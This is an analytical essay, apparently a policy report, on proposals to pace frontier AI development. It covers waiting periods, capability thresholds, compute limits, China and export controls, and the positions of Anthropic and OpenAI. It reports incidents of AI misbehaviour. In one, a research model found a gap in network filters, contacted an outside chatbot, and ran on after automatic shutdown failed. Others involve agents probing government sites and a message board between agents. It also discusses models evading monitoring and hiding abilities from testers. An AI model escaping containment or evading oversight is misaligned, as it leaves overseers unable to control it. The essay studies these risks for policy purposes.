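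Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days and uses each one to help build the next. Its staff work 1.5 times as fast with the newest model as with the one before. During a waiting period they go back to the older model, so they do two-thirds of their usual work each day. A 60-day wait therefore sets them back 20 days, and the next model takes 140 days instead of 120.

In general, if the newest model makes staff *s* times as fast as the previous one, a wait of *W* days delays the next model by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, unless they finish it before the wait ends. The table also includes a company that builds a model every 60 days, and the extreme case in which all work on the next model stops during the wait:

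| Wait | Model every 120 days | Model every 60 days | Model every 120 days, if all work stops |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | 125 days (+4%) | 65 days (+8%) | 134 days (+12%) |
| 60 days | 140 days (+17%) | 80 days (+33%) | 180 days (+50%) |
| 90 days | 150 days (+25%) | 90 days (+50%) | 210 days (+75%) |

A fixed wait slows a fast company more than a slow one. If the company that builds a model every 60 days had to wait 90, it would finish the next model just as the wait ended, so no model could help build its immediate successor. The rule would therefore automatically become stricter as AI research sped up.

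Lifland's more detailed model also gives delays of weeks or months. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it covers every small improvement to a model.

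In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) estimates that a 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would delay progress by 84 days, assuming that all progress stops during each wait. If staff carried on with the previous model, as in the example, the delay would be only 28 days. Häggström considers even 84 days hopelessly inadequate.

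A wait of 60 to 90 days would be far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September. To delay development that long, an agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably, or capability thresholds would have to provide most of the delay.

A company could evade the rule by training a series of slightly better models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. To prevent this, the law could require each model to be compared with the most recent one that had completed a waiting period. The law would also have to define which research counts as improving capabilities, because work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too.

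### Why he prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute

In September, Amodei suggested two ways to limit the pace of frontier AI development. The government could limit companies' compute for AI research and development, or block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. By November he was more enthusiastic about thresholds, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). He suggested that Congress could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a company has to pause.

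He prefers thresholds to compute limits because they reward safety. A company that makes its models safer can go ahead under a threshold while a careless competitor has to wait, whereas a compute limit would apply equally to both.

Compute is also becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms have contributed most of the recent progress. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls this bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

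Better algorithms could also weaken Anthropic's June framework, which covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations today, and better algorithms reduce that by two-thirds every year. In about two years, a company could train an equally capable model with 10²⁵ operations, and the framework wouldn't cover it. To prevent this, Congress would have to let an agency lower the limit as algorithms improved.

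But Kaplan's figures are weaker evidence against the compute limit Amodei suggested in September, which would cover research as well as individual training runs. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Limiting compute would therefore slow the progress that makes training cheaper. Inspectors can also count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe.

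Lifland prefers limits on research compute for now. Thresholds create better incentives, but they only work if an agency can measure both capability and safety well. Until one can, a compute limit would slow companies down more reliably.

### How the measurements could fail

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well.

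Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, testers take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next, and calculate −ln *p*. The loss is the average of these values, so a lower loss means better predictions. Researchers often convert it into perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a 10% probability would have a perplexity of 10, and one that gave them 20% would have a perplexity of 5.

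Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most obvious is that it ignores reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives his figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that o3 also had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o, and attributes much of o3's improvement to reinforcement learning.

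Companies could also cheat by making a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker, and Kaplan thinks this would have almost no downside for them. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is extremely capable but never uses the letter Z. It would give a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. Inspectors would easily notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the company's training code and data.

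Kaplan is also concerned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better methods while a limit on loss kept them from using those methods. If the government then lifted the limit, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump. They say waiting periods and compute limits have a similar problem. They still think a limit on loss would do more good than harm, especially as one rule among several, and that a concrete number is harder to manipulate than a company's written argument that its model is safe.

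Kaplan would also track what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that worry Amodei, but they are harder to measure in time. Developers can't test what a finished model can do until they have trained it, and a model that is good at evading monitoring might also hide that ability from testers.

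METR has tried to measure how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Even with unusually good access, it found that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure about it. An agency deciding whether a company could continue training would face the same uncertainty, with billions of dollars at stake.

Safety may be even harder to measure than capability, because a test can show that a model misbehaves but can't show that it never will.

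### State laws and lawsuits

Amodei wants any federal AI law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. This is a harder line than Anthropic took in June, when it was willing to accept preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Its conditions were that the federal law be at least as strong as Anthropic's framework and override state rules only on the specific safety functions the law covered.

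The usual objection to state rules is that companies would have to follow many different sets of them. That matters less for frontier developers, because they are few and rich and could often follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. But two states could impose conflicting requirements, and a company might move its research to avoid a long waiting period in one state. A federal minimum would make such moves less likely, but it wouldn't reduce conflicts between states' requirements.

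Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states must be free to go further on frontier safety, but he would give the federal government more room to override them on ordinary matters such as deepfakes and child safety. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, leaves child safety and consumer protection to the states.

Amodei also wants people to be able to sue AI companies that harm them by failing to take reasonable care, even if the companies followed the new safety rules. This is a fairly moderate position, because the injured person would still have to show that the company was careless. Under strict liability, which applies to some unusually dangerous activities, the company would have to pay even if it had been careful. Compulsory risk assessments could make carelessness easier to prove, since they would record what the company knew.

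Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability alone isn't enough. Courts usually award compensation after the harm has happened, which doesn't help if the harm is human extinction.

### What Anthropic has done already

Anthropic has started to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. It has given METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access to its models similar to what employees have. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three things that outside evaluators will monitor: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

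After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Staff may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Parekh notes that Amodei describes his company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The company has also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. It wants to use those six or more weeks to improve the model's alignment and to keep thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay and that he may extend it.

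Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the programs that detect misuse, and restricted its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are following, including several of the company's most senior capabilities staff.

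*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay could be expensive. In Lifland's model, it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei and Lifland could both be right. Anthropic's researchers keep working while pretraining waits, so they can start in January with better methods and make up much of the lost time, but customers may have gone elsewhere by then. The delay is therefore more valuable for the security work it allows than for slowing AI.

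Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the 60- to 90-day wait until its competitors do. Waiting alone would hurt Anthropic more and slow the industry less than a rule that applied to every company, which is a reasonable argument for a law. The 14-day version is still useful practice, as Lifland points out. Anthropic can use it to find out which kinds of research a law would have to cover before Congress writes one.

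### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the belief behind all five principles, that AI will be safe enough if competent people build it with moderate caution. He calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, and that careless developers could make the risks much worse. But he doesn't think Amodei has shown that the same approach will work for superintelligence. If nobody knows how to align such a system, it could be dangerous even if inspectors confirmed that the company had followed all its procedures.

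Mowshowitz also criticises what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this, but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

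These are good reasons not to rely on the principles alone, but they aren't reasons to reject them. Capability thresholds could answer Mowshowitz's main criticism, because an agency could keep blocking a model until someone showed it was safe. Whether they did would depend on how much proof the agency demanded. An agency that accepted the industry's best current practice would approve the standards that Mowshowitz considers inadequate, while one that demanded strong evidence that a superintelligent system was aligned could end up imposing the long pause that Amodei rejects.

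## How does he answer the objection that slowing down helps China?

Amodei rejects a long pause partly because he fears that China would use the time to get ahead. The obvious objection to the slowdown he does want is that it carries the same risk, and his own premises strengthen that objection. In June, he wrote that powerful AI would probably be the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation, and that a country three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also thought AI might make autocratic repression permanent. If he is right, letting China get ahead could be irreversible, and democracies should accept a good deal of risk to avoid it. The danger is greater if, as he claims, AI now speeds up AI research, because a small lead could grow quickly.

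A slowdown could do real damage by giving China more power over other countries, because that power depends on its relative strength in AI. Repression inside China hardly depends on who has the best model, since existing models already let a large state read its citizens' messages, and faster American progress wouldn't free anyone there.

### Slowing by no more than the lead

Amodei answered in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He expects Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent.

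He repeated the point on X on 6 December. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes him saying that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause alone. He would support a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, but thinks the chances are "very low", especially of keeping it in place for long. He considers a "global slowdown" more realistic, and expects it to come from several things at once. Democracies would regulate their own companies, while export controls, action against copying and better security at AI companies would hold China back enough to make that regulation feasible. China would also slow itself a bit, and governments would negotiate some limits, such as a ban on the most horrific military uses of AI.

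The weakest part of his answer is the idea that China will slow itself. Amodei argues that AI threatens the Communist Party's control, much as the country's technology industry did. Beijing did stop the payments company Ant Group from listing its shares in 2020, and fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion the next year. But a government can censor chatbots without slowing the research behind them, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes both national programmes to put AI into manufacturing, health care and government, and Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years.

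### Does a year or two fit inside the lead?

Brookings puts China's best models "several months or more" behind the American frontier. Amodei wants an extra year or two, and The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he expects at least that much from a global pause. An American delay longer than the gap would put China ahead unless something delayed Chinese developers too. The delay they would need is:

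Chinese delay = American delay − current gap + lead the US wants to keep

The table assumes that the US wants to keep a lead of three months.

| Current gap | Chinese delay needed for a one-year American delay | Chinese delay needed for a two-year American delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 months | 11 months | 23 months |
| 8 months | 7 months | 19 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 15 months |
| 24 months | none | 3 months |

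Eight months is a reasonable reading of "several months or more". With a lead that size, even one extra year requires holding China back by seven months. American companies have kept some of their strongest models from the public, so the true gap may be larger than comparisons of released models suggest.

Anthropic's paper on AI leadership in 2028 argues that the right policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, according to cryptonewz's *Anthropic Outlines 3 Measures to Keep US Ahead of China in AI*. That lead would allow one year of delay and perhaps most of a second. But the US would have to build it first, and Amodei forecasts the botnet danger within a year of September 2026.

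He also makes two claims that don't quite fit together. Slowing down by the full length of the US lead uses it up, but in September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing that lead. That would require China to slow down by as much as the United States does.

### How much time chips can buy

Export controls are meant to cause most of the delay in China's AI development. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

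The obvious counterexample was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released an impressive and apparently cheap model in January 2025. Amodei responded that year in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year, and DeepSeek's model fit that trend. Since better algorithms help everyone, whoever has more chips still gets the better model. He thought this made export controls more important, because a rival with a billion dollars' worth of chips could now build something much more capable.

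His figure allows a rough estimate of the lead that the controls provide. According to cryptonewz, Anthropic's paper cites a projection that the US could have 11 times as much AI compute as China. If algorithms become four times as efficient every year, Chinese developers would need about 21 months to make up for that gap. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, that would take only about 12.5 months. The rapid progress that makes Amodei want to slow down therefore also shortens the lead that more chips provide. The real lead might be longer, since researchers need chips to discover better algorithms.

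Some chips also get past the controls. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for training AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). When senators questioned him about sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, Huang said he had not believed that it was diverting chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

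### The three bills

Three bills in Congress would tighten the controls in different places:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other rivals, much as it can with arms sales.
- The MATCH Act is about the machines that make chips. It would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American limits on selling them to China, and would extend US rules to their companies if they refused.
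- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location, and would make sellers tell the government about chips that ended up in the wrong place.

In June, Amodei called the pending MATCH and OVERWATCH bills a good first step. OVERWATCH has since become part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The chip rules still had opponents a month later, when Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to pass a bill that wouldn't harm the chip industry.

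OVERWATCH would matter most if a president wanted to loosen the controls. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. MATCH would work more slowly but might have a larger effect, because a country that can't buy chipmaking machines has trouble making substitutes for the chips it can't buy. The Chip Security Act deals most directly with smuggling.

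### Huang's case for selling

Parekh notes that Huang and Amodei have disagreed about China all year. The first principle in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) is that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. Huang has long argued that refusing to sell to Chinese companies sends them to domestic suppliers such as Huawei, which can then spend the money on better chips.

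That is a real drawback, and it grows over time. But China was trying to replace foreign chips well before the controls, so Nvidia's sales might delay its independence without preventing it, while Chinese developers would benefit from the chips immediately. That immediate help matters more if powerful AI is a few years away, as Amodei believes, but Huang has the better argument if it is decades away. In January, Amodei compared selling such chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but that comparison ignores the chips' many ordinary uses.

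Amodei and Huang disagree less about the goal than it seems. Huang also wants America to get the most advanced chips first and to be able to get more of them than any other country. He has an obvious interest in selling chips, but Anthropic also has an interest in keeping them from its Chinese competitors.

### Copying and open models

A company short of chips can save effort through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic had already barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate, as Chhabra told the Senate.

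The best reply to the objection that slowing down helps China also depends on distillation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American pacing would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill. *America First* suggests something similar about open models from the rest of the world, but calls this speculation.

If half of Chinese progress depends on American models, a one-year American delay would slow China by six months, and an eight-month gap would shrink to two months instead of disappearing. To keep a three-month lead, about 58% of Chinese progress would have to depend on American models. For a two-year delay, the figure would be about 79%, which seems implausibly high.

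An American slowdown would hold China back less if Amodei's crackdown on distillation worked, because Chinese progress would then depend less on American models. A successful crackdown could still slow China by itself. Better security helps whether or not the crackdown works, since a thief who copied a model's weights could erase an eight-month lead in a day.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what pacing can do about misuse. If the best Chinese open model is eight months behind, any dangerous ability that American regulators hold back will be available to everyone about eight months after an American company could have released it. Defenders would have that long to prepare, or longer if China also restricted such models. Huang defends open models because researchers can examine them and improve their safety. They can, but if a model turns out to be dangerous, nobody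 can withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded.

### A lead in what?

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never says what a lead consists of. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues for judging a lead by a specific difference in what one side can do to the other, such as a cyberattack that the other can't detect or recover from, and by whether that difference survives the next model release.

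This is a serious problem for a plan that lets democracies slow down by the length of their lead. An agency would have to measure the lead before using it, and might get different answers for cyberattack and robotics. Amodei gives the example of AI-driven drones. A country needs factories, minerals and supply lines to field them, and China already makes most of the world's small drones. A few months' advantage in models might not make up for that.

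Bauschard also says Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI might escape human control but assuming that China's AI will obey the state. This criticism is less fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes considers both possibilities. Amodei says Chinese projects will run alignment risks, and that they could dominate democracies even if they avoid alignment failures.

Bauschard's most worrying point is that an overwhelming American lead could provoke a conflict. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought US companies were close to artificial general intelligence. If the US had a lead big enough to allow two years of safety work, Beijing might think this was its last chance to act.

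The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. The fear was that an authoritarian state could use the technology to gain "unspecified advantages", and sweeping export controls followed in October 2022. Talk of a race can feed nationalism on both sides, as each treats the other's precautions as threats and takes more of its own. It can also lead people to confuse repression at home with aggression abroad, which don't always go together.

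The fear of China has some basis, since Beijing refuses to rule out taking Taiwan by force. But the way Amodei describes the danger makes it easy for a politician to adopt his warning about China and ignore his request to slow down.

### A coalition of democracies

The coalition Amodei proposed in June would share chips and chip-making equipment among its members and deny both to adversaries. Members would also adopt compatible safety tests, defend each other against AI attacks and make it easier to approve each other's AI-designed drugs. Countries that are less natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join.

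Such a coalition could have leverage because few companies make the essential parts. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the leading chips. Those companies and their governments would also lose the Chinese sales, so Washington can't expect them to cooperate without something in return. Common rules would also help with pacing, since a developer couldn't avoid an American waiting period by moving its research to another member country.

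### The Chinese government's stated position

China officially supports cooperation on AI safety but opposes nearly everything about this coalition. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for keeping AI under human control and for testing and assessing its risks. It also rejects "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and opposes using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. A month later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks alongside the United States. In November 2024, the two countries' presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025, China proposed a new global organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai.

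These statements give negotiators a starting point but don't commit China to slowing down. They also conflict with Amodei's third step as he described it in November, which was to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China might ask for chips in return for accepting limits. That is probably the trade it would want most, and Amodei has ruled it out.

The two governments have agreed on a smaller step, which doesn't limit what either country builds. In September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauded it. If a group of AI agents escaped and started attacking computers in both countries, a quick call could help stop them and might keep one government from mistaking the incident for a deliberate attack. But a call helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister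 declined one from his US counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

*Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 next year to seek a global agreement on AI safety, and that Amodei supports this. China belongs to the G20, so it would at least be present at the talks. Any serious deal would also need American support, and President Trump has rejected pacing.

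### What inspectors could verify

Checking where a chip is may be the easiest part. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip within 1,000 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, a chip that replies that quickly can't be in mainland China. Nvidia has developed its own technology to detect smuggling, Fleet Intelligence, though Huang says no company can stop smuggling alone.

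Knowing where chips are isn't enough to tell what they are being used for, because an AI company uses the same chips to train new models and to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could look for large training runs, but these are getting easier to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, assuming they run at 40% of their peak speed. A datacenter that size needs so much power and cooling that satellites could probably spot it. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 3,200 chips, which would fit in an ordinary datacenter. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so an agreement that covered only larger runs would already miss them.

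Chips could in principle keep a secure log of their computations, but nobody has shown that such a log would withstand a government that owns the chips and wants to cheat. Algorithms are even harder to monitor, because a researcher can carry an important discovery on a single sheet of paper.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to pace AI development. They could read training code and question staff, which satellites can't do. But under an agreement with China, each country would have to let in people it suspected of spying, or both would have to trust a neutral body that doesn't exist yet. Even then, evaluators could inspect only the laboratories they knew about. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union joined a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no inspections, and it went on to run an enormous secret weapons programme.

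Imperfect inspection is less dangerous for a country with a lead. If inspectors would need six months to discover a secret project, a country nine months ahead would still have time to respond, but a country three months ahead would not. This gives Amodei a good reason to support keeping the export controls during negotiations. But China is behind, so it has no such margin and would need much stronger proof that American companies had slowed down.

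## Where do rival companies and the US government stand?

American companies and the US government would have to agree on slowing down before the United States could ask China to do the same. Many people who build frontier models want at least the option to slow down. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, has endorsed pacing and has twice stopped some of its training. President Trump has rejected pacing, although his government has held back new models by other means.

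### What employees asked for in July

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement. They write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

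The AI workers who signed the statement don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them and said they didn't want a pause. That probably helps explain why so many people signed, since the statement could appeal both to people who wanted to slow down immediately and to people who only wanted the ability to do so later.

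The statement's website has listed 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than the press reported. Of the first 20 names, eight are from Anthropic, four from Google, four from OpenAI or its foundation, three from Meta and one from the start-up Thinking Machines. These 20 include the chief scientists of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but nobody from xAI or Microsoft. Amodei is the only chief executive among them. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

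The signatories know the technology well, and many presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Their concern is good evidence that worry about automated research extends well beyond Amodei. But their signatures did not commit their employers to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government gets involved.

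### What OpenAI has promised

Altman hadn't always sounded sympathetic to Amodei. In the summer of 2026, he complained about people so nervous about AI that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", which SiliconANGLE took as a veiled reference to Amodei. His concern is reasonable when applied to pacing AI development, because an authority that can stop any company from training a model has a great deal of power. OpenAI has also written that no company or small group of companies should control the economy or the basic structure of society, and Amodei worries about such control too.

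OpenAI had begun to change its position before Amodei published his September essay. On 6 September, its chief scientist called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (The News International, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down, perhaps alongside others.

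On 12 September, Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier". He also promised to match Anthropic by giving independent evaluators access similar to employees', according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). The next day he acknowledged that focusing more on safety would have a downside, but said it was worth accepting to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

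#### The evaluators

Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would send evaluators. The arrangements are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people who will spend four months at OpenAI, with "scoped rules of access", studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

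NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but he praises the choice of organisations and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling an agreement it had signed at the White House, without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge.

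Mowshowitz's criticism is fair. An evaluator with a fixed topic and end date can answer an agreed question thoroughly, but is less likely to come across a problem nobody thought to ask about. The agents' message board was one such problem. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed it in May but did not recognise its significance.

According to Constantin, Anthropic gives its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. That right has limits, as METR found with its October assessment. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, which should at least let readers judge how much its findings cover. METR is working at both companies, so it can compare them, but the overlap also suggests that few organisations can do such work. If a law required permanent evaluators at every frontier company, someone would have to train many more people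 to do it.

#### The pauses

OpenAI's pauses are stronger evidence of its intentions than its statements are. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that, after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks. It paused work again in late September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the second pause covered training and evaluating OpenAI's most capable models, and running them with tools.

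The immediate reason was an incident on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, much faster than it had detected the July attack, and an employee acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

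OpenAI won't resume training that model, which means giving up some completed work. It plans to start a new run with better alignment training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company's promise to continue "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

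These pauses were a real sacrifice, and no law required them. But each followed an incident, whereas Amodei wants companies to wait before using a more capable model, even if nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to continue. Its chief executive, Altman, has tried to keep a stock market listing from adding pressure to such decisions. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that he would delay the listing until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions". At the time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who may want fast progress too.

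### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, hours after Amodei published his principles for legislation, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

*People must remain in control of the future*, quoted by Downes (2026), proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman say that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same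 commitment.

They suggest measuring progress with perplexity, which Pachocki had already proposed and which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Besides the problems Kaplan identified, perplexity is badly suited to a limit defined relative to people. In a 2022 experiment, people predicting the next token in ordinary text did worse than even fairly small language models. By this measure, AI overtook people when it still struggled with school arithmetic. Companies could agree on a limit to how well models predict text, but it wouldn't show how far a model exceeded human intelligence.

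OpenAI has the better idea of basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. A company would have to stop when it could no longer tell whether its agents were following instructions. This test would be hard to run, but it is much closer to what the limits are meant to protect.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI does accept the central idea of Amodei's fifth principle, that more capable models must meet safety conditions before development continues, so Downes is too harsh in dismissing the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But such conditions have little force if the company itself decides whether it has met them.

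OpenAI doesn't object to government involvement in general. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. In a statement of its principles, OpenAI also says it will at times have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. It has not said which government body should be able to stop it if it disagrees.

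Competition law is also an obstacle to leaving enforcement to companies. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could at least discuss safety measures. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for slowing down has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Companies can't apply to the EU for individual exemptions of this kind, because it abolished them in 2004.

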